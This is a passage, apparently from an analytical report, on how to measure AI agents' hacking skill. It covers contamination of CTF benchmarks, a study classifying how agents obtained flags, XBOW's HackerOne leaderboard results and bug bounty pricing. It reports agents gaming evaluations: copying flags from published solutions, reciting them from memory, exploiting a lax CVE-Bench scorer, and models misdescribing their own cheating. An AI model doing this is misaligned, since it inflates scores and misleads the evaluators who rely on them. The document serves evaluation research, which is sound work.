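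The agent looked up the answers in the 71 cases that He et al. describe as "memorization events" in their survey. They also say that removing these events cut success by 29%, but that figure comes from a third experiment, which tested D-CIPHER without the search tool.

In that experiment, Lee and colleagues told the agent to solve each challenge by its own reasoning, without "pre-trained knowledge" or direct information about the task. GPT-4.1's solves fell from 26 to 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 23 to 18. Their combined total fell 29%, from 49 of 360 to 35, a drop Lee and colleagues attribute largely to contamination.

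This is weaker evidence than the live contests. A simple test for the difference between two proportions uses the pooled success rate, p = 84/720:

z = (49/360 − 35/360) / √(p(1 − p)(1/360 + 1/360)) ≈ 1.6

If the instruction had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. The test treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, although the same models attempted the same challenges in both. A paired test would use only the challenges whose outcome changed, and the number of those can't be determined from the totals, which give only a net loss of 14 solves. If the agents lost 14 solves and gained none, the evidence would be strong (z ≈ 3.7). If they lost 40 and gained 26, z would be only about 1.7.

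Even a real drop would be hard to interpret. Everything a model knows about security comes from training, so a model that took the instruction literally would also stop using ordinary knowledge, such as how a common cipher works, and the drop would overstate the effect of contamination. The drop could also understate that effect, because a model may be unable to ignore a solution it remembers or may not recognise it as a memory.

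All three models are also several generations old, and their low solve rates partly reflect the budget, since 45% of failed attempts on the old challenges ended at the $3 limit. Newer agents would solve far more of both sets. It is hard to predict whether the gap between old and live challenges would be wider or narrower, because newer models have seen more published solutions but also need them less.

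### What the logs show

Comparing totals can suggest that something other than hacking raised a score, but someone has to read the logs to identify which flags were affected. Agents have obtained answers from outside the test, and their own accounts of this are unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models that had attempted to cheat described this as wrong less than half the time when asked. AISI's staff read logs by hand before publishing results.

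The most detailed study of such logs is *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran D-CIPHER with six much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, Hack The Box and a small set called CTFTiny. They collected 1,435 attempts, each with a $3 limit, and used their own system, CTF-ABACUS, to reconstruct how each agent had obtained its flag.

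CTF-ABACUS first turns the log into a sequence of steps, each with an action and its reply. An AI judge labels every step with a technique and a phase of an attack, such as gathering information or exploitation. The judge also identifies the first step that actually exploits the target. The system finds where the flag first appears without the judge, by searching the log for the string.

The verdict depends on the order of these events. In the invoice puzzle, suppose the agent requests another customer's invoice at step 12 and the server's reply contains the flag. CTF-ABACUS would count this as a demonstrated exploit. If the flag had first appeared at step 4, in a file the agent opened while looking around, the system would record a flag from the target without a demonstrated exploit. If the flag had first appeared on an outside website, the system would record a lookup. When a flag appeared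 only in the model's reasoning, human reviewers decided where it came from.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags, as follows:

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Flag exposed in the target | 151 | 14.3% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Recalled or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

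More than a quarter of the flags therefore came without a demonstrated exploit, but memorisation explains few of these cases. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, the reviewers judged that the model had derived 115 and recalled nine. Those nine are about 3% of the 286 flags without a demonstrated exploit. Adding the lookups raises the share to 6%.

Many of the derived flags probably deserve full credit. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Cybench challenge that consists of an encrypted message and the short program that encrypted it by shifting each letter according to its position. A model that undoes the shifts in its reasoning has solved the puzzle, even if it never ran anything. However, a model that remembers an answer may also write plausible working that leads to it, which reviewers could mistake for a real derivation, so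 nine is best read as a minimum.

The exposed flags are a bigger problem, and whether a flag is exposed usually depends on both the challenge and the agent. Only five challenges exposed their flag to all six models. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 46.4% had a demonstrated exploit behind every solve and 40.3% had one behind only some solves. Removing a few badly made challenges would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

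The share of recovered flags backed by a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% to 87% across the four sets. Cybench had the highest share of flags that agents neither obtained through an exploit nor derived, at 31.0%, compared with 8.6% on CTFTiny. Agents also recovered the fewest flags on Cybench, so making a benchmark difficult does not necessarily prevent them from getting flags by other means.

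The median recovery rate on Cybench was 36%, far below the 86% that 0ca reports for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The $3 limit would explain some of the difference, and faulty test equipment may explain more. In both of the runs that Milner and colleagues describe in detail, one on Cybench and one on InterCode-CTF, the agent could not reach a server it needed. In the Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 then took the flag from a published solution. In the InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. These flags should not count, but neither run shows that the agent would have failed if the server had worked.

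When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for demonstrated exploits, every model's score fell, by a reported 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures appear to be percentage points, because the overall success rate drops from about 75% to 55%. Giving credit for derived flags as well would raise the rate to a little over 60%.

The ranking of the models changed too. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the Hack The Box challenges. The models' falls in overall score differed by at most 5.2 points, so two models could swap places in the overall ranking only if their original scores were within 5.2 points of each other. With six closely matched models, a few flags can change the order, which is a good reason to distrust small gaps on a leaderboard. The change in ranking does not suggest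 that a strong model owed its lead to shortcuts, because the size of the correction depended on the benchmark and hardly at all on the model.

### Checking the AI judges

All of this relies on AI judges to recognise an exploit. Milner and colleagues used two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in case a judge favoured models from its own developer. The two gave similar results, but both could be making the same errors. A further AI audit gave the reconstructions an average of 98.3 out of 100 for how well they fitted the logs, but the auditing models came from the same families as the judges and may miss the same errors.

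The human check is more persuasive. Security researchers examined 92 of the solves without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts of a demonstrated exploit and 86.7% of its verdicts of an exposed flag. These percentages fit 72 of 77 and 13 of 15, so the true rate of agreement on exposed flags could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 96%.

The overall result is more reliable than the individual verdicts because errors in the two directions partly cancel. If the people were right whenever they disagreed with the system, and the sample was typical, the system mislabelled about 50 of the 770 demonstrated exploits and missed about 20 exploits among the 151 exposed flags. Correcting these errors would lower the share of demonstrated exploits only from 73% to 70%. An evaluator who wants to disqualify a particular solve still needs a person to read the log.

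Even people can't classify some cases. In a very easy challenge, the author may have intended only that the solver open the right file, so there is no clear line between exploiting a flaw and finding an exposed flag. Milner and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a fault of such challenges that does not affect more substantial ones.

Checks that take less effort work badly. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that searched for telltale keywords in the command that first produced the flag. It marked 28.2% of the demonstrated exploits and 29.0% of the unsupported flags as suspicious, so it could not tell them apart. A command that lists the readable text in a program may be part of a careful analysis or may just print an exposed flag, and only the steps around it show which. Spot checks can also miss cheating when it is rare, which is one reason CAISI recommends using AI tools to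 search whole sets of logs.

A narrower search of the logs can still rule out the simplest form of recall, in which the agent recites a memorised flag. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own methods, looked for runs in which the agent submitted a flag before doing any real work on the target, or without support in what it had observed. Successful runs on NYU CTF Bench and AutoPenBench, another test set, generally showed neither pattern. They typically used hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than reciting a flag would take.

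### What the logs cannot show

A log records what an agent did, but not whether the model worked out the method or recalled it. Suppose a model recalls from a write-up that the invoice puzzle depends on the number in the request. The agent tries that first and gets the flag. CTF-ABACUS would correctly record a demonstrated exploit, although the agent had skipped the hard part of finding the flaw. The low count of recalled flags does not include recalled methods like this one. To detect them, evaluators have to change the tasks or test the model's memory directly.

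A model that produces a task's content before seeing it may be working from memory. According to Peng and colleagues, an earlier study of EnIGMA found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out a series of commands with invented replies, without running anything, in 38.4% of its InterCode-CTF runs. The replies sometimes contained the real contents of files or the flag, and the study put the rate of leaked solutions at 14.1%.

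*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure without its context, as a leakage rate of about 14% for "a frontier model". The figure applies to one model from 2024 on a set of old, widely published student puzzles, and it does not estimate how much of any other model's score comes from memory. It also covers only solutions that surfaced in this way, so it excludes cases where a model remembered a solution and used it without saying so.

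Contamination has persisted since then. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. On 20 general benchmarks, some of these models reproduced complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. A model that reproduces a long answer word for word almost certainly saw it in training, but failing to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that the model did not see it, because the model may have retained the idea without the wording.

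Another approach is to use tasks created after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, because the model cannot have trained on them. Cybench uses contests from 2022 to 2024 partly for this reason, and in a study of 15 published vulnerabilities, 73% were newer than GPT-4's cutoff. Peng and colleagues point out that this protection lasts only until models with later cutoffs appear.

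A fall in success after the cutoff suggests contamination, but it could also mean that later tasks are harder, the same problem Lee and colleagues faced. Comparing two models with different cutoffs helps. Suppose the newer model beats the older one by 10 points on tasks published before both cutoffs, and by 25 points on tasks published between them. Greater general skill should help on both sets, so the extra 15 points suggest that the newer model had seen some of the later tasks. This comparison can still mislead if the later tasks happen to suit the newer model, and choosing tasks by date doesn't stop an agent from looking up solutions once they are online.

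Evaluators can also rewrite old tasks. Honarvar and colleagues made 23 variants of each of 16 Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF. For some variants, they renamed everything in the program. For others, they inserted useless code or used a tool that scrambles and compresses the program to make it unreadable. The program still behaved the same way, so the same attack worked. Nine models, four of them also in a high-reasoning mode, attempted each version five times.

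The models solved 98.0% of the originals and 97.3% of the versions with new names, so they were not relying on familiar names to recognise a challenge. Combining several kinds of inserted code lowered success to 64.0%, or 55.7% when the names were also changed. The models solved between 23% and 29% of the versions run through the scrambling tool.

These falls are not a measure of memorisation, because the rewritten programs also take more work to solve. The agent made nearly twice as many tool calls on versions that combined several kinds of inserted code. In 97.9% of failures, it used up its 200,000-token budget, while repeated wrong flags accounted for only 1.1%. With a larger budget, it might have solved many of these programs.

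The falls in success rate after scrambling are evidence against the simplest kind of recall, in which a model recognises a challenge from its description and recites the flag without reading the program. Scrambling should not change the flag, so this kind of recall could still have worked. Three of the 16 challenges required little more than running the program, and models solved these even after scrambling. If they always solved these three, their success rate on the other 13 scrambled challenges was only about 5% to 12%, so few of those flags can have come straight from memory.

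Rewriting a puzzle's code cannot show whether a model remembered the method. Once the model has worked out what the code does, it may recognise the puzzle and recall how to solve it, even if the names have changed. The same limit applies to removing product names from published vulnerabilities. According to Peng and colleagues, this stops a model from recognising the target by name but does not remove its memory of how such flaws work.

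Unpublished tasks give the strongest protection against recall. XBOW kept its commissioned challenges confidential until it had finished its tests, then published the files with a canary, a unique string that should not appear anywhere else. If a later model can reproduce the string, its training data included the files. A model that cannot reproduce it may still have been trained on a solution, since a write-up could describe one without including the canary. Keeping tasks secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are fair or broken.

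Keeping tasks private does not prevent shortcuts either. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench includes private tasks, yet it had a much higher rate of successful cheating than Cybench, whose solutions are public. The CVE-Bench scoring program counted a crashed server as a success regardless of the cause, so agents could cheat without knowing the tasks in advance.

Shi and colleagues avoid published answers in a different way. They ran an automated testing tool on real programs until it reached rarely used code, then asked agents to construct an input that would reach the same place. Each target is specific to one build of the program, and the tool's input stays hidden, so agents have no public solution to remember or look up. The best agent completed 55.0% of the 60 tasks when it could check how close it was to the target. This design protects against memorised answers, but reaching a piece of code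 is only one part of finding a vulnerability in it, so the test measures a narrower skill.

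## What does a high place on a bug bounty leaderboard show?

Bug bounties avoid several problems with capture-the-flag challenges, because the targets are live systems and their unreported flaws usually have no published solutions. A leaderboard adds up each hacker's results, so someone can reach the top by finding difficult flaws or many easy ones.

### How the points work

HackerOne's main leaderboard ranks hackers by reputation, a total of points won and lost. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, the seven points for an accepted report are the same however severe the flaw. If the programme also pays a bounty, the hacker gets extra points that depend on how the payment compares with the programme's average:

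| Size of the bounty | Extra points |
|---|---|
| At least one standard deviation above the programme's mean | 50 |
| Above the mean by less than that | 25 |
| At the mean or up to one standard deviation below it | 15 |
| Lower still | 10 |

The standard deviation measures how much a programme's payments vary. Severity affects the points only through the size of the bounty, so a critical flaw and a minor one both earn seven points in a programme that pays nothing.

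Suppose Ana finds five critical flaws and each earns a bounty in the top band. She gets 5 × (7 + 50) = 285 points. Ben finds 20 medium flaws with slightly below-average bounties and gets 20 × (7 + 15) = 440 points. He also sends ten reports that programmes reject as not applicable and loses five points for each, which leaves him with 390, still more than Ana. A third hacker who worked only for programmes that pay no bounties would pass Ana with 41 accepted reports.

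The rules also encourage hackers to send doubtful reports. They gain seven points for an accepted report and lose five for a rejected one, so sending a report raises their score on average if its chance of acceptance is above 5/12, or about 42%. The threshold is lower if the report might be marked as a duplicate or as "informative" (valid but calling for no action), because hackers don't normally lose points for either.

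HackerOne acknowledges in *Expanding Reputation* that reputation "occasionally obscured quality over quantity". It therefore introduced two averages, Signal and Impact. *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as the average points per report from acceptance and rejection, from −10 to 7, and Impact as the average extra points per bounty, from 0 to 50. Ana has a Signal of 7 and an Impact of 50. Ben has a Signal of (20 × 7 − 10 × 5) / 30 = 3 and an Impact of 15.

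Signal leaves out duplicates, informative reports and reports that hackers close themselves, so someone with 50 accepted reports and 50 informative ones would have a perfect Signal. Some programmes use Signal to screen reporters. The software project Node.js asks for a Signal of at least 1.0. A hacker whose reports were all either accepted or not applicable would reach that if half were accepted.

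Neither average affects a hacker's place on the main leaderboard. HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* describes a separate ranking that multiplies recent reputation by the hacker's percentiles for Signal and Impact. A higher place there brings more invitations to private programmes. In HackerOne's example with four hackers, the first has a 40% chance of receiving each invitation and the fourth has 10%. Fewer people compete in private programmes, so a high place can make it easier to find bugs later.

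### How XBOW reached first place

The company XBOW tested its agent on CTF challenges, including the 104 it had commissioned, and then on open-source programs whose code the agent could read. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says the company entered HackerOne to see how the agent would do on live systems without the code.

HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of targets, far more than XBOW could afford to test. XBOW used language models, with some manual correction, to work out from the programmes' rules which web addresses were in scope. This sometimes went wrong, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.

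The company's software then searched for further addresses on the same sites and scored how promising each target looked, using signals such as login forms, the number of reachable pages, the site's technology and whether it had a firewall. Large organisations often run several copies of a site, for example for testing, and the copies tend to have the same flaws. XBOW grouped them by comparing their text and screenshots so that the agent could concentrate on distinct targets.

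After the agent attacked a site, programs called validators checked its findings. For cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, a validator opened the page in an automated browser and confirmed that the code ran. Other validators relied on a language model. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, credits XBOW's success to checks that don't use a language model. He also warns against trusting a language model that reports a vulnerability.

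XBOW's security staff reviewed every finding before submitting it. HackerOne's *Welcome, Hackbots*, which introduced rules for AI entrants in February 2025, requires human experts to investigate and confirm each potential vulnerability before submission. XBOW says its agent needs "no human input". That may be fair for the search itself, but people also helped choose the targets and could hold back bad reports, so the leaderboard place reflects the work of both the agent and XBOW's staff.

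The agent also changed during the competition. Waisman (2025) writes in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the company released each new capability on the platform and used the results to reduce false positives. The company's founder told CyberScoop that engineers stepped in when a task took more than 100 attempts. The ranking therefore combines the results of many versions and can't show how good any one of them was.

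In June 2025, XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard. TechSpot reported that its reputation was almost 25% higher than that of its closest human competitor. Waisman reported in August that XBOW had also finished first worldwide for the second quarter.

### How accurate were the reports?

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and the outcomes it published add up to 1,044. Programmes had resolved 130 and accepted another 303 without yet fixing the flaw. They had closed 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable. The remaining 158 were new or awaiting a decision.

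The accuracy rate could be anything from 41% to 96%, depending on which reports count:

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of all reports | 433 / 1,044 | 41% |
| Accepted, as a share of decided reports | 433 / 886 | 49% |
| Accepted or duplicate, as a share of decided reports | 641 / 886 | 72% |
| Accepted, leaving out duplicates and informative reports | 433 / 469 | 92% |
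| Anything except not applicable, as a share of decided reports | 850 / 886 | 96% |

The 49% figure is the most useful one for a company deciding whether such reports are worth reading. The 72% figure better measures the ability to find real flaws, because duplicates show that ability too. It could be slightly too high, since some duplicates may repeat reports that the programme rejected.

The 209 informative reports are the hardest to interpret. XBOW notes that many came from programmes that exclude certain types of flaw or flaws in other companies' software. Those reports may describe real weaknesses that the programme had decided not to pay for. The share of decided reports that were false ranges from 4%, if all the informative reports were real, to 28%, if none were.

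The company also states that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own totals contradict this. De Moor told CyberScoop, more narrowly, that the false-positive rate varied between 0% and 10% depending on the type of flaw. The published outcomes are consistent with that range but can't confirm it, because staff had already reviewed the reports. Nobody outside the company can work out how accurate the agent was by itself without knowing how many findings staff rejected.

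XBOW's Signal score would not reflect most of this uncertainty. XBOW's staff closed most of the 36 not-applicable reports themselves, so at most 17 of them count towards the score. If all 433 accepted reports count, XBOW's Signal would be at least 6.5 out of 7, even though programmes accepted fewer than half of the reports they ruled on.

Most of the reports in HackerOne's figures for all AI entrants are probably XBOW's, so those figures probably aren't independent support for the 49%. Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) gives 560 valid reports and a validity rate of 49%, which implies about 1,140 reports in total. XBOW alone had submitted nearly 1,060 by June 2025, though the reporting periods may differ.

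### Which flaws, and where?

Many security professionals thought XBOW had won by finding common flaws in places where few skilled people were looking. The published record supports part of this criticism.

One complaint concerned unpaid vulnerability disclosure programmes, which attract fewer professional bug hunters. XBOW says most of its 303 accepted but unfixed reports came from such programmes, so they account for at least 152 of its 433 accepted reports, or 35%. The share could be much higher, because XBOW does not say how many of the other 130 reports, which were resolved, came from unpaid programmes. The stronger claim that nearly all its finds were unpaid is therefore possible but unproven.

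The share of XBOW's reports that were valid varied widely between programmes. In a Hacker News discussion, *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, the commenter jamessinghal counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed at Walt Disney and 3 out of 43 at AT&T. Another commenter pointed out that Disney pays no bounties while AT&T pays up to $5,000, so people may already have found AT&T's easier flaws. A third replied that Disney's programme covers many more sites and AT&T's rules exclude more kinds of report.

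Either explanation weakens the link between reputation and skill. XBOW's success rate was 92% in one programme and 7% in the other, so its overall rate depends heavily on where it sent its reports. A hacker who chose only programmes like AT&T's could be more skilled than XBOW yet have far fewer points.

Most of the flaws were also familiar types. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* reports that 78% of valid findings by AI entrants were XSS. XBOW lists many other types, including SQL injection and flaws that let an attacker run commands on a server, but doesn't say how many of each it found. Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such agents find vary a lot in impact but are easy to test for and confirm with a program.

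XBOW's validators help explain this pattern. A program can check whether code ran in a browser without knowing anything about the business behind the site. The invoice flaw described earlier has no such general check, because someone must first know which customers may see which invoices. De Moor described almost the same weakness in The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025). On a medical website, XBOW had to be told that prescriptions were private. It did not recognise that a pharmacist may read many patients' prescriptions but one patient must not read another's. The top-ranked agent of mid-2025 could therefore have missed a flaw that a person can test for by changing one number in a web address.

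This is weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026, which use much stronger models. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, still saw the same general weakness in November 2026. She said in an interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), that AI is good at finding familiar types of flaw at scale but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. Her company sells access to human hackers, which gives her a reason to stress what they do better. She also cited a survey in which 72% of researchers named flaws in business logic as their fastest-growing category. That shows where researchers are putting their effort, but it doesn't measure how often agents miss such flaws.

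XBOW responded to the charge that it found easy flaws mainly by pointing to their severity. It reported that over 90 days programme owners had rated 54 of its submissions critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. That is 885 reports, about twice the 433 that programmes had accepted in total. At least 452 of the rated reports were therefore duplicates, rejected or still undecided, so the 54 critical ones may not all be confirmed finds.

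Even on these ratings, two thirds of the submissions were medium or low severity. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW had a score of around 17, which appears to be its Impact. That is just above the 15 points for a slightly below-average bounty. Impact covers only paid findings, so it doesn't measure the severity of flaws in unpaid programmes. De Moor disputed the claim that XBOW found only surface-level flaws and promised to publish more complex examples.

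Anyone can check one of XBOW's finds, a flaw in GlobalProtect, the Palo Alto Networks product that employees use to connect to their company's network. XBOW presents it as a previously unknown vulnerability affecting more than 2,000 hosts. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS* confirms the flaw and credits XBOW with finding it. The advisory classifies it as cross-site scripting (XSS) and rates its severity low, or medium for customers who have turned on an optional feature. An attacker could use it mainly to create phishing links that appear to lead to the customer's own site.

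The GlobalProtect flaw is good evidence that the agent could find a zero-day in a widely used commercial product, but not that it could find a new kind of flaw, because XSS is one of the best-known classes. The 433 accepted reports may not represent 433 different zero-days. A flaw in a shared product such as GlobalProtect can produce a valid report at each company that uses it, unless the programme excludes other companies' software. HackerOne's standard is to pay in full for the first three reports of a flaw that recurs across one organisation's systems. A company may also accept a report about a published vulnerability that it has failed to patch.

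Critics also pointed out that XBOW had led only the US ranking, and for only one quarter. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* explains that hackers appear on a country's board only if they choose to list their country, so the US board leaves out some Americans. XBOW later ranked first worldwide, which largely resolves this objection, but a quarterly ranking still favours people who report often. A researcher who spends three months on one exceptional flaw can earn at most 57 points for it.

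De Moor told CyberScoop that the agent had earned less in bounties than it cost to run, although some payments were still pending. A company that is raising investment can afford to lose money for publicity and testing, while someone living on bounties has to leave targets that don't pay. XBOW's finds are still real, but the company had different incentives from the people ranked below its agent.

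Most of these criticisms concern how XBOW compares with people, and they do much less to weaken the claim that the agent could find flaws at all. Programmes with no stake in XBOW accepted 433 reports about live systems that it had not built and whose code it had not seen. In the Hacker News discussion, the commenter moyix added that every report came with a working demonstration, which a language model cannot fake. Even if a third of the accepted reports were repeats or known flaws, almost 290 would remain. These reports support the claim that an agent could find unreported flaws in 2025 much more strongly than a CTF score would. They do not support Waisman's conclusion that AI can perform "at the highest level of security research", because leaderboard points do not measure that level.

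### Skill per target and number of targets

A leaderboard shows only the number of accepted reports, which is the number of targets tested multiplied by the average number of accepted findings per target. XBOW has described how it chose its targets but not how many it tested. If it tested 1,000 sites, it had one accepted finding for every two or three sites. If it tested 100,000, it had one for about every 230. The first rate would be impressive and the second might not be, but both would give XBOW the same place on the leaderboard.

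The rate per site is not the whole of skill either. In this invented example, a person studies a few sites closely while an agent tests thousands quickly:

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sites tested | 40 | 10,000 |
| Accepted findings | 20 | 400 |
| Findings per site | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Hours per site | 20 | 1 |
| Findings per hour | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Cost per site | $1,200 | $20 |
| Cost per finding | $2,400 | $500 |

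At seven points per finding, the agent earns 2,800 points and the person 140. The person finds over 12 times as many flaws per site, while the agent finds more per hour and costs less per finding. A company that wants a thorough test of one important system should prefer the person. The agent suits someone responsible for thousands of neglected websites, or a criminal who wants to break into any company, no matter which. Covering many targets is a real advantage for these users, so XBOW's result matters even if it comes from volume.

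XBOW used a scoring system to choose sites likely to give good returns, so the calculated rate is probably higher than it would be for sites chosen at random. Human bug hunters choose their targets too, but they cannot sort through hundreds of thousands of addresses by hand. Some of XBOW's success therefore came from its software for finding promising sites, which a skilled person could also have used.

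Researchers could estimate how much the agent itself contributed by giving XBOW's list of promising sites to an ordinary vulnerability scanner and, separately, to human testers with good automated tools. If the scanner found 350 of the 433 accepted flaws, XBOW's result would be mostly due to the list, whereas if it found only 50, the result would be mostly due to the agent. The leaderboard doesn't include such a comparison.

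A fairer test would draw perhaps 100 sites at random from those in scope and give people and agents the same time or money for each. The companies would judge the reports without knowing who had sent them, and the researchers would publish the failures as well as the successes. XBOW's earlier test on 104 challenges came closer because the agent and the human testers attempted the same tasks, but it used artificial sites. A test on live sites would be harder to run, since nobody knows how many flaws each site contains, and it would have to give full credit to whoever reports a flaw second.

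### How HackerOne changed the rankings

In response to complaints about comparing a company with individual people, HackerOne's Prins announced plans in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* to separate individuals from companies. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* then described the new leaderboard as distinguishing individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives". Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW had investors and several people behind it, and that its use of AI was not unusual among hackers.

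HackerOne's leaderboard currently separates accounts by who runs them, not by how much AI they use. HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts* explains that companies get a "Business" label and that the leaderboard shows only individuals unless the viewer changes the setting. There is no separate registration for AI agents. Under HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since 11 May 2026, companies and people working for them must identify themselves. Someone who sets up a company only to receive their own bounties still counts as an individual.

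The list of individuals can therefore include a person who runs a powerful agent from home, and the list of businesses can include a company that employs only human testers. Prins told The Star in 2025 that nearly all human hackers already used AI to some extent. So the default leaderboard doesn't measure what people can do without AI, and comparing the two lists would not show whether AI beats people.

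HackerOne has also tried to discourage hackers from sending many careless reports. According to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a hacker who misuses AI gets a final warning for the first offence, a year's suspension for the second and a permanent ban for the third. Misuse includes making up parts of a website and sending masses of poor reports to claim priority. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and blames language models for making reports so easy to produce.

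There is little public evidence of how AI entrants rank in 2026. *AI Penetration Testing Tool HACKBOX.AI Secures First Place in HackerOne's Q4 Rankings* (2026), a press release from a Singapore company, claims first place for the last quarter of 2025. It gives no number of reports, acceptance rate or cost, so it is much weaker evidence than XBOW's account. XBOW stopped trying to climb the leaderboard in August 2025 to concentrate on customers. A lower rank since then would not mean that its agent had become worse, and the strongest agents may not be competing.

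Rankings may also change as programmes adjust what they pay. Sprague expects routine findings to earn less as automated tools make them easier to find. On HackerOne's scale, this could move a typical medium finding from the 15-point band to the 10-point band. Ben's total would then fall from 390 to 290, still five points ahead of Ana, who found five critical flaws.

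## Does the size of a payout measure skill?

The size of a bounty depends on how much harm the flaw could do to the buyer, how much the buyer can spend, and how many other people could supply the same report. Difficulty affects it only indirectly, mainly because fewer people can report a flaw that is hard to find. Money still looks like a stricter measure than leaderboard points, because an organisation has to decide that a finding is worth paying for.

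### What sets the price

Most programmes pay by severity, which is a judgement about harm. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, rates a flaw as medium if it lets an attacker read or change a limited amount of data without permission. Its *Rewards Structure* gives the example of revealing the titles of issues in private projects. This definition does not include how long the flaw took to find. Under such rules, the missing check on the invoice site would earn more if it exposed full invoices rather than only their titles, although the tester would change one number in a request either way.

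Severity can also fall when the software around a flaw improves. Mozilla pays its highest Firefox bounties for attacks that escape the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what a compromised part of the program can do. Its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced that Firefox's graphics code would get its own sandbox, so flaws there would no longer count as full escapes. Such a flaw may be as hard to find as before, but it now earns less because an attacker can do less with it.

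The size of a payout depends on the programme's budget as much as on the harm a flaw could cause. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over networks, started its bounty programme in April 2019 with awards of a few hundred dollars. According to *curl bug-bounty stats*, a post on the lead developer's blog (daniel.haxx.se), the project was paying from donations and wanted to be sure it could afford the awards. The Internet Bug Bounty, through which companies jointly fund rewards for finding flaws in open-source software, later took over the funding, and awards rose to about $2,500 for a medium-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one.

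The Internet Bug Bounty's prices depended on how many companies took part. HackerOne runs the scheme, which it now calls the Supply Chain Bounty Program. According to HackerOne's *Supply Chain Bounty Table*, each sponsor chooses how much to contribute at each severity level, and the public price is the sum of these contributions. Sponsors can change their contributions or leave at any time. In an example from the Internet Bug Bounty's slides for partners, 50 companies each pay $500 for a flaw, so the finder gets $20,000 and the open-source project gets $5,000. If 40 of those companies left, the same report would earn the finder $4,000.

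Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, say the price of a security finding depends on its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, any exclusive rights, legal risk and the available substitutes. The cost of producing a finding limits the supply but does not set the price by itself. They cite a broker that reportedly offered up to $3 million for Chrome zero-days in 2024. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google offers up to $250,000 for a full chain of exploits against Chrome. The broker and Google are not buying quite the same thing, because the broker wants a reliable exploit that nobody else has. Still, much of the twelvefold gap probably reflects what each buyer can do with the exploit.

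Competition affects earnings too, because programmes generally pay only the first person to report a flaw. *Fixing a Hole*, an economic study by Ellis, Huang and colleagues, examined 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and Facebook's programme over 45 months. In Trail of Bits' summary of the data, *On Bounties and Boffins*, the 7% of participants who sold at least ten bugs received 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties, or 39%. That concentration suggests that persistent differences between hunters matter, which supports using earnings as a rough sign of skill, but it could also reflect how many hours people worked.

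The same data show that earnings can be a poor way to rank good hunters. The top 1% on HackerOne sold an average of 1.17 bugs a month and earned $16,544 a year, while the top 1% at Facebook sold 0.87 a month and earned $34,255 a year. That is about $1,180 per bug on HackerOne and $3,280 at Facebook. The Facebook bugs may have been harder to find, but they may also have been more harmful, or Facebook may have had more to spend.

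### How steady are prices?

If payouts measured skill, equally difficult findings would earn about the same from one year to the next. curl's list of published vulnerabilities gives the award for each flaw, so it shows how the price of a "medium" flaw changed:

| Year | Award for a medium flaw | Flaws published, medium or worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $200–$250 | 5 |
| 2020 | $400–$900 | 4 |
| 2021 | $700–$1,500 | 10 |
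| 2022 | $2,400 | 13 |
| 2023 | $2,400, then $2,540 | 6 |
| 2024 | $2,540 | 4 |
| 2025 | $2,540 | 2 |

The payout rose about tenfold in three years. The change in funding is the simpler explanation for most of this rise, although flaws in curl may also have become harder to find. The change also distorts comparisons between severity levels. A high-severity flaw earned $200 in June 2019, less than a tenth of what a medium-severity one earned four years later.

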